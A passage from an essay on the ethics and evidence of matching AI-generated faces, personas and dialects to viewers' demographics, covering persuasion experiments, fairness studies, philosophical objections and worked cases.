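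In May 2020, Alsan, Stanford and colleagues showed Black and Latino adults short video messages about COVID-19 from real doctors (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2021). Black participants who saw a Black doctor asked for about 8% more links to further information than those who saw a doctor of another race. The viewers couldn't talk to the doctor, and the effect was much smaller than in Oakland, although the two studies measured different decisions.

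A Black doctor may know from experience why a Black patient distrusts hospitals, and can answer questions about it. A viewer who trusts a generated face because it resembles their own is relying on a sign of shared background when there is none. The trust explanation therefore gives the least support to matching generated faces to viewers.

### Chatbots with the user's race

Chatbots can hold a conversation, so they might reproduce more of the Oakland effect than a picture can. In *Racial Mirroring Effects on Human-Agent Interaction in Psychotherapeutic Conversations*, Liao and He (2020) gave a counselling chatbot personas of different races and compared users whose race matched the persona's with users whose race didn't. Matched users felt closer to the chatbot, were more satisfied with it, felt more comfortable disclosing personal matters and were keener to continue.

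Users reported their feelings after a short conversation, so the results don't show that matching improved anyone's mental health or that the closeness would last for weeks. Chatbots in 2020 were also far less fluent than today's, and the persona may have mattered more when the conversation was weak. It could equally matter more now that a character can keep up a convincing life story.

A persona's race can affect how people judge it even when it doesn't match their own. Davis, Olsen and colleagues (2023), in *I'm Only Human?*, found that users rated a sales chatbot as more competent and more human when it appeared Black than when it appeared white or Asian. If an experiment gave a Black persona only to Black users, researchers could mistake this general preference for an effect of matching. To separate the two, they have to show every persona to every group of users.

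### When AI personalises only the words

Recent experiments on AI persuasion are larger, but most of them vary the text rather than the people depicted. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues used three language models to write advertisements for women, men, people aged 18 to 24 and people over 55 on Meta's platforms in Britain. The models adapted the tone, added themes the group might like, or emphasised different parts of the article being advertised. The advertisements didn't vary the age or sex of a depicted person.

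Personalised text didn't significantly increase engagement overall. Among older people, 14% engaged with the version that imitated their way of speaking, compared with 19% for a general version written for everyone. A separate survey asked 800 people which version was most appealing, and men, women and young adults all chose the general one most often.

Meta's system nevertheless charged less per engagement for personalised versions in most groups, so an advertiser could have a financial reason to personalise even if nobody finds the result more persuasive. The text also changed who saw the advertisement. Without any text, 62.7% of the audience was male, but wording aimed at women reduced this to 54.4%. Two of the three kinds of tailoring for older people cut their share of the audience from 14% to about 8%.

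The field test used a single article, and Meta's testing tool doesn't assign viewers to versions entirely at random. El Fraihi and colleagues therefore don't treat the engagement figures as a measure of how persuasive the text was.

A larger commercial experiment had a more positive result. Zaino's *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?* describes how Kumar and Kapoor sent WhatsApp advertisements to over 21,000 customers of an Indian retailer. Some received a video of an AI avatar speaking a script based on their past purchases. They clicked 6.5% more often than customers who received a generic video, and 9.4% more often than those who received a personalised image. The experiment personalised the avatar's script rather than its appearance. Each customer also saw only one such video, so part of the increase may be due to novelty.

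*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated social and political issues online with either a human or OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics, the odds that the participant moved towards its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent. Without that information, GPT-4 had no significant advantage over humans.

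Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no benefit from tailoring single messages. Messages that GPT-4 tailored to the reader shifted opinion by 4.8 percentage points, compared with 6.2 points for its untailored messages, a difference that could be due to chance. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models in conversations with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Personalisation added less than one percentage point, while training a model to persuade had a much larger effect.

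The largest experiment showed a small positive effect, which is consistent with a smaller study showing none. All three political experiments varied only words, so they can't rule out a larger effect from a matching face, which a viewer takes in at once and may not recognise as personalised.

### The missing test

The evidence that matching helps is strongest for minority viewers, and in the American data especially for Black viewers. An advertiser can get much of that benefit without guessing anyone's race. By Lenk and colleagues' figures, showing Black models to everyone would gain the full 0.50 among Black viewers, with little or no average loss among white viewers.

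Guessing viewers' race would produce a smaller gain than matching every viewer correctly. The surname-and-address method that Argyle and Barber tested misclassified 33.5% of Black voters in Florida. If a system showed white models to all of those people and Black models to the rest, the average gain among Black viewers would fall from 0.50 to about 0.33. This estimate assumes that a wrong guess does no harm beyond losing the benefit. Guessing has a clearer advantage when an audience includes several minority groups, since one face can't match them all.

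No single experiment here generated a face, matched it to a trait that a system had inferred about the viewer, and measured what the viewer then did. Kim and colleagues generated faces but assigned them at random. Bailenson and colleagues matched faces, but from photographs. El Fraihi and colleagues tailored advertisements to demographic groups, but only in words.

A direct test would record the system's guess about each viewer, then randomly show a face that fits the guess, a face that doesn't, or one from the model's default distribution. It would ask viewers for their actual race, sex and age only afterwards, because Forehand and Deshpandé's results suggest that reminding people of these traits beforehand could create the effect being measured.

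Such a test needs many viewers. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two faces with 80% power takes about 780. Detecting whether a matching face helps minority viewers by 0.2 standard deviations more than majority viewers takes about 3,100, even if the two groups are the same size. Comparing right guesses with wrong ones would take even more, because a good system makes few wrong guesses.

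## How people react when they notice the tailoring

People who like an advertisement showing someone of their own demographic may like it less after learning that the person was chosen to match them. *Fairness Perceptions in Demographic Targeting* (Shaddy, Friedman and Toubia, 2025) tested such reactions in 14 main experiments with about 9,400 people and in two Facebook campaigns.

### What an advertisement gives away

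In one experiment, 397 people saw a bank advertisement. Half saw a photograph of people of a single race, and half saw a racially mixed group. When they rated the strategy's fairness from 1 to 9, the single-race photograph scored 6.49 and the mixed one 7.57. The text didn't mention targeting, and a separate group had found the photographs about equally attractive, so people who saw the single-race photograph probably inferred from the faces that the bank wanted one kind of customer.

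Most of those participants were white, but Black participants reacted similarly in another experiment. They read that Toyota would advertise a car either on programmes and radio stations popular with Black audiences or on general ones. They rated the first plan 6.06 and the second 7.11. All four scores are above the middle of the scale, so people found the targeting less fair but not outrageous. These results don't contradict the evidence that Black viewers prefer Black models, because someone can enjoy an advertisement and still think the plan behind it is unfair.

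The bank's photograph gave a clue to the tailoring because it showed a group. A picture of one doctor gives no such clue, so Hussain would have to notice that doctor after doctor looked like her.

The first Facebook campaign advertised a hard seltzer, an alcoholic fizzy drink, to American women aged 21 to 44. One version began "You're a woman" and described the drink as "for women". The other left out this wording, though Facebook also showed it only to women. The version with the wording got clicks from 0.86% of the women who saw it, a click rate 38% lower than the other version's 1.39%.

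The campaign varied its wording rather than faces, and women may simply have found the slogan patronising. Facebook's testing tool also doesn't assign people to versions entirely at random. Shaddy and colleagues repeated the test and found a smaller gap in the same direction (0.74% against 0.93%).

### Relevance, control and intent

Shaddy and colleagues argue that three things affect whether people see targeting as unfair: whether the trait is relevant to the product, whether people can control it, and whether the company seems to have discriminated on purpose.

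An experiment with bandages designed for Black customers found that targeted advertising was not rated less fair when there was a product-related reason for it. When the selling point was patterns and designs, advertising directly to Black people scored 6.24 for fairness, compared with 6.99 for advertising to everyone. When the selling point was darker shades that matched customers' skin, the scores were 7.20 and 7.17.

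UCLA Anderson Review's *Ads Using Personalized Tracking Raised Privacy Concerns. The Substitute Isn't Problem-Free* describes the participants as Black, but the paper records 329 of 399 as white and 40 as Black. The result therefore mostly reflects how white people judge advertising aimed at Black people. It is also statistically weak, because a change in the penalty this large would appear by chance about 8% of the time.

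A larger experiment on snacks for women gave clearer support. Targeting women because they liked the taste scored lower than advertising to everyone (6.41 against 7.39), but targeting them because the nutrients suited their biological needs scored higher (6.97 against 6.59). By this standard, a make-up company has a good reason to show a viewer a model with similar skin, but a bank or an AI assistant drawing a doctor does not.

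Shaddy and colleagues tested whether perceived control matters by using social class, because people disagree about how much control anyone has over it. Participants who thought people had more control over their class objected less to targeting by class. Nobody can choose their race or age, but the researchers suggest that letting people opt in to targeting might give them a similar sense of control.

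Intent also mattered. When a multinational with almost unlimited resources targeted women, its plan scored 1.34 points lower than a plan to advertise to everyone. For a small local business, the gap was 0.48 points. Telling participants that demographic targeting was standard practice nearly eliminated the gap.

A match produced by optimisation might seem less deliberate, because nobody decided to show Black viewers Black actors. Shaddy and colleagues didn't test this, and the companies that run such systems are among the largest in the world. A company also has less excuse once it has measured the pattern and left it in place.

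### Why location seems fairer than race

In another experiment, 1,388 people rated a company's plan to advertise a new product. Each person read about only one way of choosing the audience.

| Basis for choosing the audience | Average fairness (1 to 9) |
|---|---|
| Race | 3.71 |
| Socioeconomic status | 4.64 |
| Gender | 4.92 |
| Geographic region | 5.12 |
| Age | 5.17 |
| Similar past purchases | 5.80 |
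| None (general public) | 5.88 |

Targeting by region scored well above targeting by race and about the same as targeting by age or gender. One likely reason is that people have more control over where they live than over their race. Region can also be relevant to a product, as with snow shovels.

UCLA Anderson Review presents this as acceptance of targeting by ZIP code, but the participants read only about "a particular geographic region", which could be as large as half a country. Nobody told them that an address can stand in for race, as it largely did for the woman called Williams in Detroit. A system that chose faces by ZIP code could show many viewers the same faces as one that used race, but people would probably rate a description of it as fairer.

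Past purchases raise the same problem. Participants rated targeting based on them almost as highly as no targeting, but behaviour can reproduce a racial pattern, as viewing history did in the two-cluster example. Participants were judging the information a company used and had no way to judge who would see which face. A company could therefore improve its rating by describing its data differently, without changing any pictures. In a fairer test, participants would learn both what information the system uses and how its pictures differ by the viewer's race.

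### Advertisements as labels

An advertisement can also affect how viewers see themselves. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) argue in *An Audience of One* that when people realise a marketer has inferred something about them from their behaviour, the advertisement acts as a label.

Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes one experiment in which 188 students browsed the internet and then saw an advertisement for a restaurant serving "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some students that the advertisement was based on their browsing, told others that it was based on their age and gender, and gave the rest no reason. Students in the browsing group were more likely to say the advertisement implied that they had sophisticated tastes and to want a discount coupon for the restaurant. Students in the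 demographic group were no more interested than those given no reason.

The label had to be plausible. Advertisements for outdoor products didn't change how people saw themselves if they had no interest in the outdoors.

Summers and colleagues studied flattering labels such as "sophisticated" and "green". A matched face could imply a less welcome label. If Price learns his searches led a system to show him frail patients, he may conclude that he comes across as frail. No experiment here tested this, but the restaurant study makes it a reasonable worry, because Price would know the label came from his own behaviour.

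Viewers also care whether a company asked for a trait or guessed it. In *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, Kim, Barasz and John had 348 people fill in a short profile, then showed them all an ad for an online art gallery. On a scale from 1 to 7, interest averaged 3.10 among people told the ad used information they had stated, 2.52 among those told it used information the company had inferred, and 2.96 among those given no explanation. A separate group found the two explanations about equally accurate, so the drop probably came from disapproval of guessing rather than doubts about the guess's accuracy.

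People can be more relaxed when they ask to see the guesses. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), participants looked at 215 inferences that a language model had drawn from their past conversations. Their comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5, and many were curious. But most found at least one inference distressing, and some worried about what others would do with it. An assistant could therefore upset most of its users at least once even if its average rating is good.

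### When the message reaches the wrong person

In *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity*, Hersh and Schaffner (2013) studied voters who received appeals meant for a group they didn't belong to. They invented a candidate for Congress who promised to represent either a broad group, such as the middle class, or a narrower one, such as Latinos. Voters rarely preferred the appeal to their own group, and voters outside the group punished the candidate enough to cancel any gains.

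Latinos rated the candidate about the same after either message, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Barack and Mitt, take note*. Other voters rated him about 25 points lower on a 100-point scale after the message aimed at Latinos. Hersh estimated that 25% of the people whom campaigns target as Latino don't identify that way. When he looked himself up in a campaign database, he was listed as an unmarried Protestant, though he is married and Jewish.

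Together, these figures show how much a correct guess would have to gain. If a quarter of the recipients are the wrong people and each rates the candidate 25 points lower, the other three quarters must rate him 8.3 points higher for the campaign to break even:

25 × 0.25 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 8.3

This assumes that people wrongly listed as Latino react like other non-Latinos. A picture would probably put people off less, because showing Price a South Asian doctor doesn't involve a promise to put anyone else's interests first.

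Targeting sometimes works. In *When Pandering is Not Persuasive* (2011), an earlier version of the work, a Republican who promised to work for religious conservatives gained more than 20 points among born-again Christians. Only about 7% of that sample was Hispanic, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit among Latinos. In two of three experiments by Flores and Coppock (2018), Spanish-language ads raised a candidate's support by 5 percentage points among bilingual voters, but Americans who spoke only English reacted very negatively.

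Fortune (2019) reported on experiments by the political scientist Mara Ostfeld in which white Democrats were less likely to support their party's candidate after seeing messages aimed at Latinos. Campaigns therefore have a strong reason to show each version only to its intended audience. Hersh and Schaffner saw this as a legitimate concern for democracy, because a candidate can make promises to one group that the rest of the public never hears.

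### Chatbots that use a minority dialect

A chatbot persona can match a user's way of speaking as well as their appearance. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) tested such matching with 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of Queer slang, which is common in LGBTQ+ communities.

Participants watched two short videos and answered difficult questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. A simulated chatbot offered suggestions in standard American English for one video and in the participant's own dialect or slang for the other. Participants could accept each suggestion or work out the answer themselves. GPT-4 had written the dialect and slang phrases in advance, and the researchers kept only those that at least four out of five reviewers found convincing.

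Speakers of African American English preferred the chatbot that used standard English (Cohen's d = 0.44). They also trusted it more (0.19) and accepted slightly more of its suggestions (0.12). Speakers of Queer slang had no clear preference. The chatbot that used slang felt more like a social presence to them (0.23) but frustrated them more (0.25).

Participants' comments varied just as much. One wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!" Another thought the chatbot's African American English sounded "like a joke and not natural".

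An accurate match can still offend, since these participants had stated their identity and said they knew the dialect or slang. Basoah and colleagues suggest that a chatbot using African American English seems to claim an identity it can't have. Clumsy imitation may also be part of the problem. The task may matter too, since several participants thought slang was out of place in factual answers. The chatbot gave fixed replies rather than holding a conversation, so people might react better to a fluent companion chatbot.

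Liao and He, by contrast, found that users felt closer to a counselling chatbot whose persona shared their race. People may accept a persona that matches them but dislike one that imitates their speech, so a company should test the persona and the speech style separately.

User satisfaction can also be misleading. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026), which studies companion chatbots with an assigned race, points out that such characters could adapt to a user's beliefs and reaffirm stereotypes. A user who expected the stereotype might be satisfied with the result.

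### Telling viewers that the model is synthetic

An advertiser could disclose that a system chose the model to match the viewer, that the model isn't a real person, or both. *Synthetic Diversity* (Hadi, Uduehi and colleagues, 2026), a working paper published in May, reports a series of online experiments on how consumers respond when companies disclose that the diverse models in their advertisements are AI-generated. According to its subtitle, the race depicted influences the response. An advertiser therefore can't assume that a label tested on pictures of white models will have the same effect on pictures of Black models.

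Even a viewer who matched the picture perfectly might object that the company wants to look diverse without hiring anyone. Another viewer might approve of synthetic models but object to a guess about their race. Viewers wouldn't learn about the guess from a label that says only "made with AI".

### Why a click isn't consent

If people like a matching face but dislike learning that a system guessed their race, tailoring may work best when nobody notices it. An optimiser can end up favouring unnoticed tailoring without anyone deciding to hide it. In the seltzer campaign, a system selecting for clicks would have favoured the version that didn't mention targeting, because it got more of them. Those clicks don't show that women agreed to Facebook targeting them by sex, since that version didn't mention it.

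Disclosure sometimes works better than secrecy, though. Kim, Barasz and John found that on trusted platforms, disclosing practices people consider acceptable made advertisements more effective. Most of Shaddy and colleagues' experiments asked people directly about fairness, which few would think about while scrolling. The standard-practice result suggests that objections may also fade as matching becomes normal, but people can get used to matching without agreeing to it.

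A company could measure how much its results depend on viewers not knowing about the tailoring by showing the same matched picture to two random groups and telling only one of them that the system had guessed their race or age. If the notice reduced clicks as much as the wording did in the first seltzer campaign, the formula for paired accounts implies that about 6,200 viewers per group would be enough to detect the drop. A large platform could collect that many in minutes.

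Even then, a viewer might click after the notice only because they wanted the drink. To find out whether people consent, the company would have to ask them before guessing their demographics, make refusing as easy as accepting, and leave matching off for anyone who doesn't answer.

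## The ethical arguments for and against

A company that asks viewers before guessing their demographics still needs a reason to match the people it depicts to them. The arguments for matching are about what viewers would gain from seeing people like themselves.

### What viewers could gain

A realistic picture has to show somebody. If a model's default leaves out people like Hussain, and being left out repeatedly harms her, a company that could include her has a reason to do so. *An Image of Society* (2021) gives both premises some support. It found that image search results showed 42% women for an occupation whose workforce was half women, and 16% people of colour for one whose workforce was 22% people of colour. Both the mix of people in the results and participants' own race and gender affected whether they felt they would belong in an occupation.

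A company could instead correct the default for everyone, without guessing any viewer's demographics. This is a good reply, but it gives Hussain less than matching would. Suppose her group makes up 5% of the population and the corrected default reflects that. If she asks for ten pictures of a doctor, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none of the doctors will be from her group. Showing every group equally would improve her chances, but the doctors would then look less like the country's population.

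Ignoring race can also be disrespectful. *The Indignities of Color Blindness*, an essay about decisions by the state, argues that colour-blind rules demean people who identify by race, because the rules exclude race but let other parts of a person's background count. Suppose Hussain had told her assistant that she was British Pakistani and loved cricket. If the assistant put cricket in her pictures but refused to use her ethnicity, she might reasonably ask what was wrong with her ethnicity. Because the essay's argument is about how people identify themselves, it supports using what Hussain has said much better than it supports guessing from her surname. Eidelson (2020) goes further and argues that respect can require racial inferences.

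Some pictures are also more useful when the person in them resembles the viewer. Someone with a rash needs to compare it with a picture of a rash on similar skin, and a girl choosing her school subjects may learn something from a picture of a woman engineer. But each of these reasons supports matching only one trait for one purpose. The need to see a rash on similar skin doesn't justify matching the age of the pictured patient, or any trait of a pictured doctor.

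The last argument for matching is that it gives people what they would choose anyway. Assistants constantly fill in details that users leave out, and if Hussain would pick a South Asian doctor, drawing one saves her a step. But race is a poor guide to who wants a match. Many speakers of African American English preferred a chatbot that didn't use the dialect. Suppose a system guesses race correctly for 70% of viewers, and 60% of viewers want a match, whatever their race. Then 42% of viewers get a match they want, and 28% get one they don't want. Asking each viewer once would do better, so this argument supports offering a setting more than guessing.

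### Whether a correct guess can wrong someone

Hussain might object to the guess itself, even if it is right and causes no harm. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Basu argues that a belief can wrong a person. Her main example is Spencer, who works in a restaurant and believes that a Black diner will tip less than the white diners because studies show that Black diners tip less on average. Basu grants that Spencer has read the evidence correctly and feels no ill will. She asks readers to accept that he still seems to wrong the diner, and then looks for the source of the wrong.

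Basu argues that Spencer may wrong the diner even if the service is no worse. Basu gives the example of Jake, a security guard who hates his employer. Jake believes that a customer called Jada has stolen the purse she is carrying, but he lets her leave exactly as he would if he thought it was hers. Basu expects readers to feel that Jake has still wronged Jada. She doesn't have to find out to be wronged, just as someone who cheats on a partner wrongs them even if the partner never learns of it.

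The fault may instead lie in the biased habits of thought behind such beliefs. Basu thinks this explains only part of the wrong. A more general objection is that people can't choose their beliefs, so they can't have duties about them. Basu replies that this principle is less obvious than the judgement that Spencer does something wrong.

Spencer's belief is unflattering, but a guess that Hussain is South Asian is not. *Doxastic wrongs, non-spurious generalizations and particularized beliefs* ("doxastic" means relating to belief) argues that a belief can wrong someone even if it is true and not negative. If so, a correct and neutral guess about Hussain could wrong her too. But Basu deliberately leaves open which racial beliefs wrong people, and her examples all involve a person who believes something. A probability of 0.7 in a company's database may not be a belief. The objection also doesn't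 apply to a system that optimises for clicks, because that system has made no guess about race, even if it ends up showing different pictures to viewers of different races.

*There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* rejects Basu's conclusion. It separates a belief from everything related to it, and denies that the belief alone wrongs anyone. Hussain can accept this and still complain, because besides forming a belief about her, the company searched her emails for signs of her background, stored the result and used it.

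Wachter and Mittelstadt give her complaint a more practical basis in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*. They object that companies use AI to draw unintuitive and unverifiable conclusions about people, and that data protection law does too little about it. In a summary for the Oxford Internet Institute, they call for standards on when a company may infer sensitive traits from sources such as clicks, and on how thoroughly it must test its methods before and after it starts using them.

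Some guesses about ethnicity could meet such a standard. For example, a hospital might estimate its patients' ethnicity to check whether it treats every group equally well. The case is much weaker for an assistant that reads Hussain's emails to choose a face for a picture, because the benefit is small and the assistant could ask her instead.

### Whether matching demeans people

The philosopher Deborah Hellman looks at how people are treated rather than what anyone believes about them. In *When is Discrimination Wrong?*, she argues that distinguishing between people because of a trait is wrong when it demeans any of them. In *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect* (2014), she adds that the person or body responsible must also have power over those affected. Her account explains why racial segregation wronged even people who defied it and didn't feel humiliated.

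An act's social meaning determines whether it demeans someone. In *Moreau's Pluralism about Discrimination*, Hellman (2020) discusses the philosopher Sophia Moreau's example of remote indigenous communities in Canada that lack safe drinking water. Any community without safe water has a serious complaint, but for indigenous communities the failure is also insulting because it echoes a stereotype of them as dirty.

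By this test, showing Hussain a South Asian doctor and Price a white one probably demeans neither of them. It would be different if a system drew white viewers as managers and South Asian viewers as cleaners. A critic might compare separate pictures for separate races to segregation, even when every picture is flattering. The comparison is weaker here because segregation kept people out of schools and waiting rooms, while Hussain can ask for a picture of a different doctor. It is more troubling for advertisements on a very large platform, because viewers there can't change the picture and can't easily avoid the company.

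Moreau thinks discrimination can also wrong people by denying them "deliberative freedom", roughly the freedom to run their lives without working around other people's assumptions about them. Her test is whether the burdens someone bears come from their own choices or from what others assume about who they are. Hussain could object on these grounds to a picture that puts her in a sari because of her surname. Even a charming picture would make her deal with somebody else's idea of a South Asian woman.

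Hellman suspects that denying people autonomy, which Moreau treats as a separate wrong, is itself a form of demeaning treatment. In her view, it fails to treat people as equals only because societies such as Canada and Britain value autonomy so highly. The disagreement matters for flattering stereotypes. Hussain may have a small complaint about the sari on Moreau's account, but on Hellman's she has one only if the picture demeans her or other South Asian women. Hellman also writes that she is increasingly drawn to the idea that discrimination involves several different wrongs.

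### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who study the ethics of technology, define manipulation as deliberate, hidden influence on someone's decisions. Unlike people who are persuaded or coerced, manipulated people don't know that someone is trying to influence them, so they can't take the influence into account. Manipulation is worse if the manipulator exploits a weakness or targets a particular person, but it doesn't require either.

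An influence can count as open even if people don't understand the psychology behind it. Smokers can easily work out why a cigarette packet has a frightening picture on it. Suppose they later learned that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to require the pictures, hoping that smokers would take up drinking instead. They would rightly feel manipulated, because the real purpose had been hidden.

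Someone who sees a bank's advertisement knows that the bank chose an appealing face, but probably doesn't know that the bank guessed their race first, or that their neighbour saw a different face. Personas can hide the same kind of targeting. Uber's staff used female personas in messages to drivers, most of whom were men, because research suggested that men would respond better to a woman. A driver who thought a woman called Laura was writing to him couldn't take this tactic into account.

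There are two good replies to the charge of manipulation. First, manipulation has to be intended, and an optimiser can produce a match that nobody intended. That doesn't excuse a company that has noticed the pattern and kept it without telling viewers. Second, many pictures aren't meant to influence a decision. If Hussain asks for a picture of a doctor to illustrate a talk, a matched face isn't manipulative, though it may be presumptuous.

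### A college that shows applicants different students

Some matched pictures also give viewers a false belief. Suppose 4% of a college's students are Black. The college shows Black applicants a photograph of five friends on a lawn, two of them Black, and shows everyone else a photograph of five white friends. Both photographs could be genuine. But if the college picked five students at random, the chance that at least two would be Black is only about 1.5%:

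1 − 0.96⁵ − 5 × 0.04 × 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.015

A Black applicant may look at the photograph to judge whether she would often be the only Black person in the room. The college has therefore misled her about what she wanted to find out, and it did so because she is Black.

The college could reply that every prospectus is selective, and that it wants Black applicants to feel welcome. That would be more convincing if it showed everyone the same photograph, because current students could see it and object. When only Black applicants see it, hardly anyone who knows the college can correct the impression. Printing the true percentage of Black students under the photograph would remove most of the deception and still let the college welcome Black applicants. Using AI-generated students would make the deception worse, because even the two Black students in the picture wouldn't be real.

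Whether a matched picture deceives viewers depends on what they think it represents. People expect a college's photographs to show its students and a film's artwork to show its cast, which is why Netflix's pictures of Black actors in minor roles annoyed viewers. They don't expect a drawing of a doctor in a slide show to represent the staff of a particular hospital.

### Whether each group would see a different society

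Matching could harm society by showing everyone mainly people like themselves, even if it harmed no individual viewer. In a country that is 80% white, an image model that drew doctors in the same proportion for everybody would show each viewer about one nonwhite doctor in every five. If the model instead matched every viewer's race perfectly, white viewers would see only white doctors and other viewers would see no white doctors. Assuming that people in both groups asked for pictures equally often, 20% of all the doctors drawn would still not be white, so an auditor who looked only at the total would find nothing wrong.

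This objection assumes that people learn from pictures who does what in their society. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, tested this idea with four jobs that few Americans know much about, such as peruker (wigmaker). Their 130 participants saw image results in which either 90% or 50% of the workers were men. When asked whether a man or a woman was more likely to do the job, participants chose a woman 31% of the time after the mostly male pictures and 58% after the balanced ones. They were also more likely to choose the female candidate after the balanced pictures.

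In another experiment with 137 people, pictures showing 70% women made participants more likely to think of a woman, so pictures can push beliefs in either direction. But Vlasceanu and Amodio deliberately chose unfamiliar jobs and asked their questions right after showing the pictures. Most people have met doctors, so pictures of doctors probably change beliefs less.

The effect seems smaller for more familiar jobs. In an experiment in *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), 423 Americans searched Google for either images or written descriptions of jobs in science, technology and the arts, then rated each job from −1 (female) to 1 (male). On average, ratings were 0.06 further from neutral after image searches than after text searches. The gap was much larger for some jobs, such as "model", which was rated −0.32 after text searches and −0.62 after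 image searches. A test of unconscious associations suggested that some effect remained three days later, but Guilbeault and colleagues treat that result as only suggestive.

*Representativeness and face-ism* cites an earlier study in which image search results shifted people's estimates of the gender mix in occupations by about 7%. These experiments make it likely that pictures affect beliefs about who does which job, usually by a modest amount. But the evidence is mostly about gender, and none of the experiments showed different groups different pictures for months, as matching would.

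Pictures may also affect how people feel about other groups. In 2005, Schiappa, Gregg and Hewes proposed that getting to know people on screen, which they called parasocial contact, can reduce prejudice much as meeting them can. They found that viewers were less prejudiced after watching television programmes featuring gay men. Perfect matching would remove such contact. White viewers would lose the most, because in a mostly white country they are less likely to meet people from minorities in daily life.

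But a television series lets viewers get to know someone over many hours, which a picture of a doctor doesn't do. The contact argument is therefore weak for single pictures and much stronger for chatbot characters, which people may talk to every day.

The best reply to the whole objection is that people already don't share one picture of society. They choose different programmes, newspapers and neighbourhoods, and the pictures they share often leave minorities out. A company could also show minority viewers people of their own group and show everyone else a mixture. In the imaginary country, one in five of the doctors shown to white viewers would then still not be white. That would avoid most of the collective harm, but the company would have to guess everyone's race and deliberately treat the groups differently.

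### A leaflet about a skin condition

Suppose a clinic's AI assistant writes an illustrated leaflet about eczema for each patient. The case for matching is unusually strong here, because eczema that looks red on pale skin can look purple, brown or grey on dark skin. A patient who sees the wrong picture might not recognise the condition. The leaflet also demeans nobody and is openly meant to inform.

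Skin tone is the relevant trait, however, and race is only a rough guide to it. A wrong guess could do medical harm, which makes guessing harder to defend here than for a decorative picture. The clinic can avoid guessing by printing pictures of the same condition on several skin tones, or by showing a row of tones and asking which is closest to the patient's own. Printing several also helps a parent whose child has a different skin tone.

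Deception is a separate risk, because an image model may draw a convincing rash that doesn't look like eczema. A doctor should check every generated picture, or the clinic should use photographs of real patients who have consented.

### An advertisement for a bank

A savings account works the same way for everyone, so a bank can't say that its customers need to see a matching face. The match is mainly meant to make them trust the bank or notice the advertisement. If the bank guesses their race without telling them, the practice fairly clearly meets the definition of manipulation, even if the effect on each viewer is small.

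Matching can also deceive people. In the mortgage experiment with AI-generated families, minority viewers who saw minority families agreed more that the lender catered to people like them. Whether a real bank does so depends on whom it lends to and what it charges them. A bank that unfairly turns down Black applicants but shows Black viewers Black homeowners misleads them about how it will treat them, and they could lose the chance to buy a home.

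The bank could say that it is only trying to include people whom banks have long ignored. That is a worthy aim, but the bank can pursue it by showing everyone a mixture of families, which didn't put white viewers off in the same experiment. Matching would be most objectionable if the product changed with the face, for example if white viewers saw a mortgage and Black viewers saw an expensive short-term loan. That would demean people in Hellman's sense, even if the faces were friendly.

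### A companion persona

Many people would want some control over whom they talk to every evening. A lonely Pakistani grandmother in Bradford might prefer an AI companion who speaks Urdu and seems to know what her childhood was like. If she asks for one, the company hasn't guessed anything about her, and it would need a good reason to refuse.

If the company guesses a viewer's demographics instead, nearly every objection applies. She may resent the guess, and the character may turn out to be a stereotype. If the character mentions a childhood in Lahore, it is describing a life that nobody lived. She may know that it is software and still trust it more because of the story, which matters if the company later uses the character to sell her something.

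Some of these problems remain even when a Pakistani user asks for a companion who matches her. A crude Pakistani character could demean other Pakistani people even if she finds it funny, especially if a company that employs few of them designed it. Matching would also deprive her of parasocial contact with a character from another group, though she might fairly reply that she wants a companion to ease her loneliness, not to improve social harmony.

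A company might avoid all this by banning personas with an ethnic background. Moreau discusses a French ban on "dwarf-tossing" that took away the job of Manuel Wackenheim, a man with dwarfism who earned his living by letting people throw him. Moreau thinks that the ban may have been right overall, because the practice encouraged people to see those with dwarfism as objects, but that Wackenheim still had a justified complaint. The grandmother would have a similar complaint about a ban on personas like hers, even if the company had good reasons for it.

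### Which objections survive consent

Consent means little unless people know what they are agreeing to. Hussain has given her assistant access to her emails, but she hasn't necessarily agreed to let it infer her ethnicity from them. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* examines whether someone who gives up privacy over some information also gives it up over whatever others can infer from it. If so, the assistant hasn't violated her privacy. But she still hasn't agreed to have the inference used in her pictures, and a company that wants her consent to that should ask for it separately.

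The table assumes that the viewer has been told about the guess and its purpose, and has freely agreed to both.

| Objection | Skin leaflet | Bank advertisement | Companion persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guess wrongs the viewer | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| The treatment demeans or stereotypes people | Hardly arises | Remains if the product differs by race | Remains for other members of the group |
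| The influence is hidden | Hardly arises | Answered | Answered, unless the persona's purpose changes |
| The content deceives | Remains if the rash is inaccurate | Remains if the bank's record doesn't fit the picture | Partly answered |
| Each group sees a different society | Hardly arises | Remains | Remains |

Asking viewers for consent best answers the objections to guessing their demographics and to matching them secretly, because both concern acting without viewers' knowledge or permission. It answers the objection to deception less well, because a Black applicant who agrees to see Black students hasn't agreed to be misled about how many the school has.

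A viewer's consent does least to address harms to other people. Hussain can't accept an insult on behalf of everyone who shares her background. Individual consent doesn't answer the collective objection either. Each viewer might reasonably prefer a matched picture, since one person's choice hardly changes what people know about their society, but all of them might regret the result if nearly everyone chose the same way.

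## US law on housing, job and credit advertising

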